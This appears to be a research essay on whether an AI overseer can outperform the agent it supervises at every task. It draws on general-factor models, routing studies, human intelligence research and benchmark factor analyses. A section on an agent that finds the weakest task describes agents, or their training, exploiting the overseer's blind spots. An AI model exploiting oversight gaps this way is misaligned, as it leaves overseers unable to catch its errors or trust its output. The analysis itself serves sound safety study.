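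At r = 0.50, the gap has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the smallest of 10 gaps has an expected value of about −0.2, and the smallest of 100 about −1.5. With 100 tasks, an overseer that is two units ahead on average is therefore expected to be about 1.5 units behind on its worst task. At r = 0.77, the expected smallest gap is 0.8 for 10 tasks and 0.06 for 100, so the overseer is close to a tie on its worst task of the 100.

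Adding tasks lowers the smallest gap, but slowly. The expected extreme of n normal draws cannot exceed √(2 ln n) standard deviations, which is only 5.3 for a million tasks. To have a 95% chance of dominance at r = 0.50, the overseer needs a lead of 3.6 for 10 tasks, 4.6 for 100 and 5.5 for 1,000. These leads are very large, but each tenfold increase in the number of tasks adds only about 1 to the lead required. At r = 0.90, a lead of 1.8 is enough for 1,000 tasks.

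### A team of specialists

If no overseer has a large lead, a developer might use several. Suppose k specialists each have the same general ability as the agent, and their specific skills are all independent. On any one task, all k + 1 are equally likely to be best, so the agent is best with probability 1/(k + 1), and some specialist beats it with probability k/(k + 1). This holds for any s above zero and doesn't require a normal distribution.

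A single overseer with no lead over the agent beats it at all 10 tasks with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) shows that when any two options are compared on m independent criteria, one dominates the other with probability 1/2^(m−1). This is twice the overseer's (1/2)^m because either option may be the winner. With ten specialists, the probability that every one of the 10 tasks has at least one specialist who beats the agent is (10/11)¹⁰, or about 0.39.

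The team's chance of covering every task falls sharply as the number of tasks grows. Ten specialists cover all of 100 tasks with probability 0.00007. For an even chance, a team needs 14 specialists to cover 10 tasks and 144 to cover 100, so it has to grow about as fast as the list of tasks. A lead in general ability, where one is available, is a far more efficient way to cover a long list.

The calculation also assumes that someone knows which member to trust on each task. Research on routing, which means choosing a language model for each question before any model has answered it, suggests this is hard. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and even the best fell 10 to 30 percentage points short of a perfect choice made in hindsight. The routers had mostly learned how good each model was overall, which corresponds to the general part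 of the model above, and had missed the specific parts. They favoured strong models even on questions that only a few models, often weaker ones, got right. Using ten times as much training data, together with larger encoders and fine-tuning, improved accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

It is easier to know which model is best at a kind of task. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 20 small models on 15 datasets and found that none led in every domain. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average accuracies from that comparison: 68.0% for the best single model, 71.9% for the best router, 73.1% for using the best model on each dataset, and 91.6% for a perfect choice on each question. Choosing by dataset improves on the best single model by about a fifth as much as a perfect choice would, and the best router already achieves most of that improvement.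 On the 410 questions that at most three models answered correctly, two of the leading routers were right only about a quarter of the time.

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, obtained a more encouraging result with 14 recent models and 294 questions. The best single model missed 29 questions that another model answered correctly in both of two runs. Assigning one model to each of seven task types recovered 21 of them, and also accounting for the question's language recovered two more. But Lee chose the assignments using the same questions that he scored them on, which biases the result upward. Repeating the test with identical settings also changed 5.37% of the individual scores, so small differences between models on a test like this mean little.

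Some of the apparent value of a perfect choice is luck, because when there are many models, one of them may guess right. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, estimate that lucky guesses inflate accuracy by up to 8.7%. After correcting for this, they still find that a perfect choice among 21 models would cut errors by 54% on average compared with the best model on each benchmark. Most of these researchers work at Martian, a company that develops model routers, but Lu and colleagues also found that most of the gap remained when they sampled each model ten times. So models do have complementary strengths, but current methods for choosing a model for each question cannot use most of them.

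A team could avoid the choice by rejecting an answer whenever any member objects. But if each of ten members wrongly objects to 5% of good answers, and they err independently, the team rejects about 40% of good answers.

### Skills that vary together

The model treats the overseer's specific strengths as unrelated to the agent's. Two models with similar training data probably have similar strengths, so the gap between them varies less from task to task. If c is the correlation between their specific strengths, the standard deviation of the gap becomes s√(2(1 − c)). At r = 0.50, with the same lead of two units, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance of winning all of 10 tasks from 0.44 to 0.79, and all of 100 from 0.0003 to 0.10. If the agent tends to be strong where the overseer is weak, as may happen with a human overseer, c is negative. A correlation of −0.5 lowers the chance of winning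 all of 10 tasks from 0.44 to 0.27.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This makes it more likely that the better of two models dominates the other. It also makes a team of specialists less useful, because members with the same weaknesses cover few extra tasks. An overseer that is slightly better than the agent at a task can still miss the agent's errors, because it is prone to the same ones.

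A system's specific skills may also be correlated across tasks. Someone who is unusually good at algebra for their general ability may be unusually good at geometry too. Allmendinger and colleagues note that dominance is more likely when criteria are positively correlated and less likely when they are negatively correlated. In the extreme case, 100 tasks that draw on only ten distinct skills count as ten tasks.

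Tests on people show that correlation between abilities makes weak spots less common but doesn't eliminate them. In *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery*, about 16% of children scored at or below the 5th percentile on at least one of five tests. If the five scores had been independent, the figure would have been 23%.

### The number of tasks and the shape of the gaps

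Real work does not come as a fixed list of tasks, so the number of tasks, n, is partly a matter of choice. If there were no general factor, a short list would rule out nearly all dominance. According to *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (2026), the threshold for N systems with independent skills is about 2 log₂ N tasks. For a thousand systems, that is about 20 tasks, and with many more than 20 it is unlikely that any system dominates any other.

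Splitting a task changes the chance of dominance only if the pieces need different skills, so ten nearly identical exercises barely change it. Broad tasks can hide specific weaknesses. If a task averages over m independent skills, the standard deviation of its specific part is s/√m, so broad tests will give a higher r than narrow ones for the same systems. As long as r is below 1 and new tasks keep requiring new, independent skills, the chance of being better at every task approaches zero as the number of tasks grows.

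The normal distribution may also understate how large an overseer's gaps can be. Suppose the overseer has an independent 1% chance on each task of a complete blind spot that general ability cannot make up for. Its chance of winning all of 100 tasks is then at most 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37, even at r = 0.90, where the table shows a nearly certain win. For 10 tasks the limit is 0.90. A larger lead does not raise these limits, so the developer would have to find the blind spots and cover each one separately.

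Some tasks have a highest possible score, which makes it easier for the overseer to dominate. If the overseer makes no mistakes in arithmetic, for example, an agent can at best tie with it on that task, and dominance allows ties.

### An agent that finds the weakest task

The table's last two columns matter most if the agent can look for the overseer's weak spots. At r = 0.50, an agent that works on randomly chosen tasks will be better than the overseer at about 8% of them. If it can pick the overseer's weakest task out of 10, there is a 56% chance that it will be better at that task. With 100 tasks to pick from, it will almost always be better at the one it picks. The agent can end up exploiting these weak spots without intending to, because training rewards whatever the overseer misjudges.

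For safety, the relevant n is therefore the number of different tasks that the agent or its training can explore. If a team of specialists oversees the agent, the agent can also gain by moving towards questions where the team is likely to trust the wrong specialist.

A developer can reduce n by restricting what the agent may work on. At r = 0.64, cutting the number of tasks from 100 to 10 raises the overseer's chance of being better at all of them from 0.05 to 0.74. For the same chance with all 100 tasks, the overseer's lead would have to grow from 2 units to 2.9.

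## Arguments that general intelligence makes skills even or uneven

The chance that an overseer dominates an agent depends heavily on r, the share of variation in skill that comes from a general factor. The previous section took r as given, but whether it will be high for advanced AI depends on what general intelligence is and how systems acquire it.

### One method or many

The case for flat profiles is simplest if general intelligence is a single method that works on any problem. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, a forum post, borrows Yudkowsky's definition of general intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimisation" and compares two hypotheses. On the compact hypothesis, a procedure that is not assembled from narrower ones can efficiently solve real-world problems. On the ensemble hypothesis, such a procedure either does not exist or is hopelessly inefficient, and a generally intelligent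 system works by selecting, generating and combining narrow problem-solvers.

The two hypotheses differ most over how far an improvement at one task carries over to others. On the compact-method hypothesis, if a developer improves a system's forecasts of crop yields, its forecasts of elections and engine failures should improve too, as should its forecasts in unfamiliar fields. A system with a better version of the method would outperform a system with a worse version at almost every task. On the ensemble hypothesis, better crop forecasts may not improve the system's election forecasts. The more intelligent of two systems would have more or better narrow solvers, but it may lack one that the other has.

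The post's main evidence is that the human brain has specialised circuits even for closely related tasks. Adults with damage to one region of the visual cortex can lose the ability to recognise faces while still telling objects apart, and a much rarer condition has the reverse effect. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The post concludes, with little confidence, that human intelligence looks more like an ensemble. But in people born blind, the visual cortex handles other tasks, such as reading braille, which suggests that a more general learning process builds the specialised circuits.

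A commenter argued that the post should distinguish three kinds of system: one that applies a single process to everything, one that builds special processes as it needs them, and one that is limited to the processes it already has. People are partly like the second and partly like the third. A system of the second kind can still benefit broadly from an improvement that makes it better at building new processes. The commenter added that transfer is incomplete even with a single process, because much of what a chess player learns is about particular arrangements of pieces and doesn't help in Go. The post's author replied that a better way of building processes mostly makes a system learn new fields faster, and does not raise its accuracy in the fields it already knows.

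If the author is right, an overseer with more general intelligence learns faster than the agent but is not necessarily more skilled. An overseer that learns twice as fast will still be worse at contract law if it has studied the subject for one year and the agent for three. Another commenter asked why an AI system could not learn every field, since many copies can study in parallel. That would close gaps caused by unequal study, provided the developer can afford it.

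### Generality as a threshold

Some alignment researchers treat generality as a threshold property, which a system either has or lacks. They compare it to Turing-completeness. Turing-complete computers differ in speed, but they can all carry out any computation if they have enough memory and time. By analogy, a system that can form a model of any new situation and plan with that model could in principle work on any problem. These researchers use people as their example, since someone who hears the rules of an unfamiliar game can work out a strategy before playing it. On this view, nobody can build a system that is general only within mathematics, because inventing a new branch of mathematics takes the same machinery as inventing a deception.

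Critics reply that computers became Turing-complete decades ago, and that adding planning algorithms to them did not produce general intelligence. Proponents answer that the planning algorithm has to be able to use any model the system constructs. Another objection is that people who are outstanding at mathematics can be poor at reading or manipulating others, so the two skills seem to be separable in humans, the only general intelligence we know.

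If the proponents are right, a system above the threshold could eventually learn to do anything that a system below it does. But they accept that a newly general system might at first rely mostly on its old habits, so a well-practiced narrow system could still beat it at many tasks. If both systems are above the threshold, the argument gives no reason to expect either to be better at every task, because they can differ in speed, memory and knowledge. The argument is also mainly about what a system could learn in the long run, while an overseer needs the skill when it judges the agent.

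### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

The best-known mathematical argument for specialisation comes from the no-free-lunch theorems. As *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) summarises them, no algorithm outperforms any other when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems of a given type.

Suppose, for example, that two systems have learned from the same data and must answer yes or no in three new cases. There are eight possible sets of correct answers, and the theorem gives each the same weight. A system that answers yes every time gets all three right for one of the eight sets, two right for three of them, one right for three, and none right for one. Its average is 1.5 out of 3. A system that answers yes, no, yes has the same tally but does well on different sets.

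So, given the same data, neither system can be better on some problem and at least as good on every other, because that system's average over all possible problems would then be higher, which the theorem rules out. Taken literally, the theorem means that a better way of learning cannot make an overseer better at every conceivable task.

This matters little if most conceivable tasks never arise, and there is good reason to think they don't. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of zeros and ones is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Because there are so few short programs, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten digits shorter than the string. Nearly all strings therefore have no pattern. The same is true of nearly all the problems the theorem averages over, and no learning method can help with a problem that has no pattern.

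The 2011 paper shows that if simpler problems get more weight, in keeping with Occam's razor, some algorithms do better than others on average. Some even have very good properties on all structured classification problems, but they are computable only in the limit, so no real machine can run them to completion. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the built-in biases of neural networks suit it well.

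In a structured world, then, the theorems allow one system to dominate another on the tasks that matter, but they do not show that it will. Whether it does depends on what kind of structure the tasks share. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* suggests that the more structure a set of problems has, the better a single method will do on it. The commenter who distinguished three kinds of system was not convinced and imagined a flat plain with a hundred tall, sharp spikes. Knowing this landscape can help a searcher a lot, but the searcher still has to find each spike separately. Real fields of work might be like that, each with regularities that are useful only within it.

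The theorems also assume that both sides get the same amount of data or the same number of trials. An overseer that runs the agent's own search method for longer sees every candidate solution the agent saw, and more, so the best one it has seen is at least as good as the agent's on every problem, even one with no pattern. ALBA's overseer gets part of its advantage this way. But the overseer has to recognise which candidate is best, and for many tasks that is the hard part of oversight.

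### A fixed budget

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a system that could learn everything would have to divide finite data and computation among tasks. A system that concentrates these resources on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads them over many, and as the number of tasks grows without limit, the share for each approaches zero. Training on several tasks at once can help when they have common structure, but it can also cause negative transfer, where learning one task makes a model worse at another because they compete for the same capacity. The paper concludes that a single system used both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either.

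The strength of this argument depends on how much training transfers between tasks. Suppose an overseer divides 100 units of training equally among ten tasks, and an agent puts 20 units into one of them. Without transfer, the overseer has 10 units on the agent's task and is worse at it, despite having five times as much training in total. It would need more than 200 units in total to be better. But suppose each unit of training on one task is worth half a unit on each of the others. The overseer then has the equivalent of 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55 units on every task, while the agent has 20 on its own task and 10 on the rest, so the overseer is better at all ten. With these amounts of training, the overseer is better at every task if each unit is worth more than a ninth of a unit on the other tasks.

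Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Training and design choices specific to that task made it much more accurate than earlier systems. This shows how accurate a specialised system can be, but not how well a general system with the same data and computation would have done. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which scale with computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field, but they don't think it counts against specialisation. A developer may need to know less and less about proteins to build a good system, they argue, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

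Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a broad system could match a specialist if it had specialised parts inside it. Some language models already send each input to a subset of their parameters, which they count as a form of specialisation. Whether it is called specialisation doesn't matter for oversight, because a single model that contained a good specialist for every task could still have a flat profile relative to the agent, although it would be expensive to build.

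The budget argument therefore predicts gaps between two systems mainly when they divide their budgets differently. If two models have the same mix of training but one has more of it, that one should be better at every task. Successive models from one developer may come close to this. A person and a model divide their budgets differently, because evolution and education set the person's allocation. Magnus Carlsen is often called the greatest chess player ever because we compare him with other people. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that he is bad at chess by computer standards, and that it isn't difficult to write a program that beats him.

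Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have disputed the claim that people are specialised. They distinguish general intelligence from universal intelligence, and argue that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have finite time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points can be true, but an overseer with a deadline faces the limits Goldfeder and colleagues describe, whatever it could have learned in unlimited time.

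### Training on what is easy to check

Developers divide their budgets partly by how useful each skill is, but they can train most intensively where answers are easy to check. A computer can run a program against a set of tests, verify a formal proof or determine who won a game, and can do so millions of times. Judging a legal strategy takes an expert's time, and the expert may be wrong. Goldfeder and colleagues note that systems with well-defined objectives can surpass people through self-play or large-scale simulation, without imitating anyone. Without such an objective, training has to rely more on human examples and ratings.

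A newer model trained in this way might score 30 points higher than its predecessor on coding but only 5 points higher on contract law. It would still be better at both, but its lead would be small where work is hard to check. This is bad for oversight, because automatic tests can do part of the overseer's work in coding, but no such test exists for contract law, so the overseer has to rely on its own judgement where its lead is smallest. If the agent comes from a different developer that paid experts to rate legal work, that small lead may disappear.

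Practice on checkable problems could reduce the unevenness by teaching habits that help elsewhere, such as breaking a problem into steps and looking for mistakes, as the compact hypothesis predicts. Commercial pressure could also reduce it, because developers have a reason to work on the weaknesses their customers notice. But they may work hardest on weaknesses that show up in published tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that laboratories optimise their models against known benchmarks, a feedback loop with no counterpart in the psychological testing of people. A model could then have even scores on the tested skills and be much weaker at skills that nobody tests.

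### What causes the general factor in people

People are the best-studied case of general intelligence. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively, a pattern now called the positive manifold. *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities across the Lifespan* describes his two-factor theory, which explains the pattern with a general ability, g, and a separate ability for each task. The previous section's model has the same two parts.

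*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reviews the evidence for g, the general factor underlying people's scores on cognitive tests. g typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in those scores, and it also predicts job performance and educational attainment. It depends little on the choice of tests, since general factors extracted from independently constructed sets of tests correlate at above 0.95. But specific abilities and measurement error account for about half the variance, so a person with a higher g will still do worse at some tasks than someone with a lower g.

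Psychologists disagree about whether g is a cause. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and others have identified it with processing speed or a particular brain network. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that positive correlations can arise without any such cause. In his sampling theory, the mind has many small, independent components, and each test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate because they share components.

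Suppose there are 1,000 equally important components and each test uses a random half. Any two tests share about 250 of the 500 components each uses, so their scores correlate at 250/500 = 0.5. With ten such tests, the largest dimension accounts for about 55% of the variance, well within the range psychologists find for g. Yet on average, only about one of the 1,000 components affects all ten tests.

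Thomson's theory predicts weaker correlations between narrow tasks. If each test used only 100 of 1,000 components, two tests would share about 10 and correlate at 0.1. A person whose components were better on average than someone else's would usually beat them at broad tasks but often lose at narrow ones. That person would need to be at least as good on every component to be sure of winning or tying at every possible task.

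Mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, also explains general intelligence without a single cause. It holds that abilities start out unrelated and then help one another grow. For example, a child who reads well can learn more mathematics from a textbook, and a better memory helps with both. A gain in one ability would eventually spread to others, so a person who is ahead overall should tend to pull ahead on more tasks over time.

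All three accounts fit the same correlations measured at one point in time. A statistical general factor is enough to estimate how often an overseer will outperform the agent on tasks like the ones tested. Extending that estimate to a new kind of task is riskier if g has no single cause, because the new task may draw on components the tests didn't measure.

Mutualism predicts that abilities become more closely related as children grow up, while Raymond Cattell's investment theory predicts that they become less closely related, because children invest their general ability in different subjects according to their interests and schooling. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), a systematic review of 51 studies with 264,300 participants, did not find the weakening of g that investment theory implies. It found some sign that abilities become more closely related in adolescents,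 but the effects were negligible.

Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, studied specific abilities using data on 17,979 American children who took tests of mathematics, reading, science, working memory and cognitive flexibility up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade. For each test, they estimated a loading on g and a loading on an ability specific to that domain. A loading measures how strongly scores depend on a factor, and in a simple linear model its square is the share of variance that the factor explains.

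The loadings on g stayed about the same, but most of the specific loadings rose. In mathematics, the specific loading rose from roughly zero at entry to kindergarten to 0.41 in fourth grade, when it explained about 17% of the variance. In working memory, it rose from 0.08 to 0.54, or from under 1% of the variance to about 29%. Both fell slightly in fifth grade. So the general factor persisted while the children developed specific strengths. Bardach and colleagues also found some evidence that specific skill can compensate for lower general ability, most consistently in reading and science, though the effects were small. Similarly, a specialised agent may be able to compete in its field with an overseer of greater general ability.

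### Whether abler people are more specialised

In 1927 Spearman proposed that correlations between abilities are weaker among more able people, an idea now called ability differentiation or Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If he was right, one person is less likely to outperform another at everything when both are very able than when both are less able, even if the gap in general ability is the same.

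*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance and variance* describes a test of this on 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Researchers split the children into high and low scorers on verbal reasoning and analysed their results on seven other tests. The largest dimension accounted for 43.6% of the variance among low scorers and 36.2% among high scorers. Splitting the children by numerical ability gave a difference of about five percentage points in the same direction, and splitting them by spatial ability gave a difference of about seven.

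If all seven tests correlate equally, which is a rough assumption, the figures imply a correlation of 0.34 among low scorers and 0.26 among high scorers. In the previous section's model, a person who leads another by two standard deviations in general ability would then do better on all 10 tasks with probability 0.19 among low scorers and 0.10 among high scorers. Measurement error lowers both correlations, so the true probabilities are probably higher, but the difference between the groups is large enough to matter.

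Later work mostly agrees on the direction of the effect. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017) covered 408 studies from a hundred years of research and found that correlations and g loadings fall as ability rises. The 2022 review also found that most evidence supported ability differentiation, in both children and adults, and judged the effects large enough to matter in practice. Of Bardach and colleagues' 34 estimates, 26 supported differentiation, six showed no significant effect, and two, both from the first round of tests, pointed the other way. Most of the effects were small.

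Individual studies are less consistent. *Scant evidence for Spearman’s law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) reports tests of British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The general factor explained more variance in the less able group at every age, but the difference was mostly not significant. According to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, only a little more than half the studies in one meta-analysis directly confirmed Spearman's hypothesis, and the right statistical method is still in dispute. Results from the Wechsler intelligence tests also conflict. Earlier data from several countries' versions showed no differentiation. According to PsyPost's *how age and ability alter the structure of human intelligence*, a newer analysis, *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (Breit, Brunner and colleagues, 2025),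 found g to be much weaker in highly able people.

Some of the apparent effect may be an artefact of testing rather than a result of how ability is structured. A child who is ill, unmotivated or unable to follow the language of the test will do badly on everything. Such children end up among the low scorers, where their uniformly poor results raise the correlations between tests. Sorjonen and Melin (2020) simulated disturbances of this kind in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* and found that they can produce the pattern Spearman predicted. The simulation does not show how much of the observed effect such disturbances explain.

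If differentiation is real, one explanation is that a few basic processes, such as working memory, limit how well less able people do at almost every task. In abler people these processes are no longer the main limit, so knowledge, interest and practice have more influence on what each person does well. An AI overseer and its agent would follow the same pattern only if a few basic processes also limit weaker models at most tasks but are no longer the main limit in stronger ones.

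## What correlations between test scores show

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI models much as psychologists do in people, by giving many models the same tests and checking whether those that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. A strong factor makes it more likely that the better of two models is better at everything. It is much weaker evidence about whether the gap between a model and a person is similar across skills.

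### From a table of scores to one dimension

The usual method is principal component analysis. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, a standard test for AI systems. The analyst subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that every benchmark has a variance of 1. Each benchmark then gets a weight, and each model's weighted scores are added up. A computer finds the weights that make these totals vary most between models, subject to the rule that the squares of the weights sum to 1. The resulting totals are the first principal component. The computer then repeats the search for a second component, whose totals must be uncorrelated with the first, and continues until there are as many components as benchmarks.

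If two benchmarks correlate at 0.8, the first principal component accounts for 90% of the variance in their scores. It weights the benchmarks equally, so it amounts to a model's average score. The second component is the difference between the two scores and accounts for the other 10%. With K benchmarks that all correlate at r, the first component's share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. Even with five unrelated benchmarks, the first component would account for at least 20% of the variance, while a share of 90% on five benchmarks implies an average correlation of about 0.88. The correlation is the better figure for the earlier model of an overseer and an agent, because it doesn't depend on how many benchmarks the analyst included.

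Chance alone makes some components larger than others, so researchers use parallel analysis to decide which ones to keep. They shuffle each column of scores to destroy the correlations, then recalculate the components, and repeat this many times. They keep a component only if it is larger than nearly all of its shuffled counterparts.

### One large component and a small one

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explains about half the variance, and all its weights are positive. The benchmarks with the largest weights include graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, programming and video games,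 and their weights range only from 0.19 to 0.30. A model that does well on one of them therefore tends to do well on the others.

With this many benchmarks, half the variance corresponds to an average correlation of a little under 0.5. With r at 0.50, the earlier overseer with a lead of two standard deviations was almost never better than the agent at all 100 tasks. Even this estimate of r may be too high. Many models have not taken every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models. This method assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on the rest, which the analysis is partly meant to test.

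The second component is on the border of statistical significance, and the remaining components are about as large as chance would produce. Its largest positive weights are on simulated office work, operating a desktop computer and building factories in a game, and its negative weights are on understanding video, visual physics and research-level mathematics. A colleague of the post's author recognised this as the pattern of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models that score highest on this component are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Those five include both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component has little to do with overall strength. An OpenAI model overseeing a Claude model might be stronger overall but worse at operating a computer.

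### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which one dimension would dominate the scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, and everything else improves with it. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them.

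Suppose a developer's models gain 10 points a year on each of ten benchmarks. One improvement could produce all ten gains, as in the deep world, or ten teams could produce one gain each, as in the contingent world. The table of scores and its components would be the same in both cases. Models from developers with more money would also be ahead on every benchmark in either world.

Like the earlier contrast between a single compact method and an ensemble of narrow ones, this one matters for tasks that nobody has tested or trained for. In the contingent world, an overseer with more general ability will be better at those tasks only if its developer happened to invest in the skills they require.

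Both worlds have precedents. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models, trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI counts the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and on models that carry out long tasks, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence for the contingent world, although training on such data might also improve performance on other tasks.

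A better test would use a benchmark for an unusual task that no model has trained on, and check whether scores on it correlate with the general component. But outsiders don't know what a model has seen in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which biases the choice of benchmarks.

Scores may also correlate because the benchmarks overlap. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and finds that a single factor explains 75% of the variance. It takes this as evidence of a general capability but also as a weakness of current testing, since many of the benchmarks seem to measure the same thing. The number of factors depends on the tests used. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026)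 describes an earlier analysis of 29 models on a broader collection of tests, which found separate factors for language modelling and reasoning.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

If developers are specialising, the general factor should shrink over time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, tests this with the scores of 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible scores are available, because early models were never tested on the later benchmarks and developers stopped reporting results on the older ones. Eight benchmarks have enough models in common to compare, and all 28 correlations between them are positive, with a mean of 0.82.

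The first component's 90% share, cited earlier in discussing the overseer model, comes from the 19 models with scores on five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Part of that 90% arises because later models are better at everything, so a sample that spans several years will show strong correlations between benchmarks even if those correlations are weak among models of the same age. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share fell to 77%, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.71, but was still far larger than chance would produce.

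The lower figure applies when the overseer and the agent are about the same age. At r = 0.71, an overseer two standard deviations above the average of its contemporaries would beat an average agent at all of 10 tasks with probability 0.87, and at all of 100 with probability 0.26. For tasks narrower than these benchmarks, r and both probabilities would be lower. A newer overseer also benefits from the rise in scores over time, but scores rose unevenly, by 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH.

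Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, leaving out GPQA Diamond. The first component explained 92% of the variance among the eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among the four released from September 2024. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component must explain at least a third of the variance in the last group whatever the scores are. One unusual model can also change the result a great deal, and parallel analysis cannot be applied to so few models.

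A different calculation shows no sign of a collapse. Krakauer added the models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the first component's share each time. It never fell below 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. Because the early, weak models stay in the sample, this method would be slow to show a change among the newest ones. The best evidence of a decline comes from comparing two periods, with seven models in each, on all five benchmarks. The share fell from 92% to 77% between them.

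Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation, as developers began to build models that reason at length, use tools or concentrate on code. Test ceilings could also have contributed. When most new models score near the maximum on a benchmark, more of the difference between their scores is due to chance, and the benchmark's correlations with others weaken even if the models have not become more specialised. The paper describes its statistical conclusions as provisional because the sample is small.

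The same caution applies to its claim that models trade one skill against another. After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. But the first component weights the benchmarks almost equally, so removing it leaves roughly the difference between each score and the model's own average. Those differences must sum to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. Even if the specific skills were unrelated, the mean correlation across five benchmarks would be −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at −0.80. This suggests that models differ in whether they are better at hard reasoning or at routine execution.

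### Larger samples

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied far more models, starting with 3,862 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and keeping 591 after removing near-copies. All correlations between the 12 tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73, whereas people's scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a narrower factor linked the tests of knowledge and reading.

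Some of the difference comes from the tests. Many of them had hundreds or thousands of questions, which the models answered without getting tired, so the models' scores contain little random error. Random error weakens correlations. If a typical subtest for people has a reliability of 0.88, as one widely used manual reports, removing the error would raise an average correlation of 0.475 to about 0.54. Ilić and Gignac also point out that their tests cover a narrower range than human intelligence tests and include nothing on spatial ability. Nine of the 12 tests come from MMLU, and the three composites of factual knowledge correlate at 0.98 or more. Comparing the models with people's scores on verbal tests alone is fairer, and those scores correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, still below the models' 0.73.

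Ilić and Gignac had predicted four narrower abilities under the general one, but that model gave impossible values, and a single factor fitted poorly. They chose their final model after seeing the data, and added three links between pairs of similar tests to make it fit. The general factor is strong enough that these choices probably don't account for it, but they make its exact share uncertain.

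Total scores can hide differences between the questions within a test, so some recent work analyses each answer separately. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible factor structures using more than 4,000 models' answers to questions from six benchmarks. It settled on a structure with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark, as in the earlier model of an overseer and an agent. This structure predicted held-out answers at least as well as any of the others. General ability rose steadily with model size, but most of the benchmark-specific factors did not. The main exception was the factor for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies heavily on knowledge.

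This implies that a larger overseer will usually have more general ability than a smaller agent, while its specific strengths depend more on training. Hardy and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions in a chat format greatly raised its specific skill at following precise instructions. The same training was associated with lower specific skill at working through long stories such as murder mysteries, although that estimate was less reliable. A developer can therefore change the shape of a model's skill profile without changing its general ability much.

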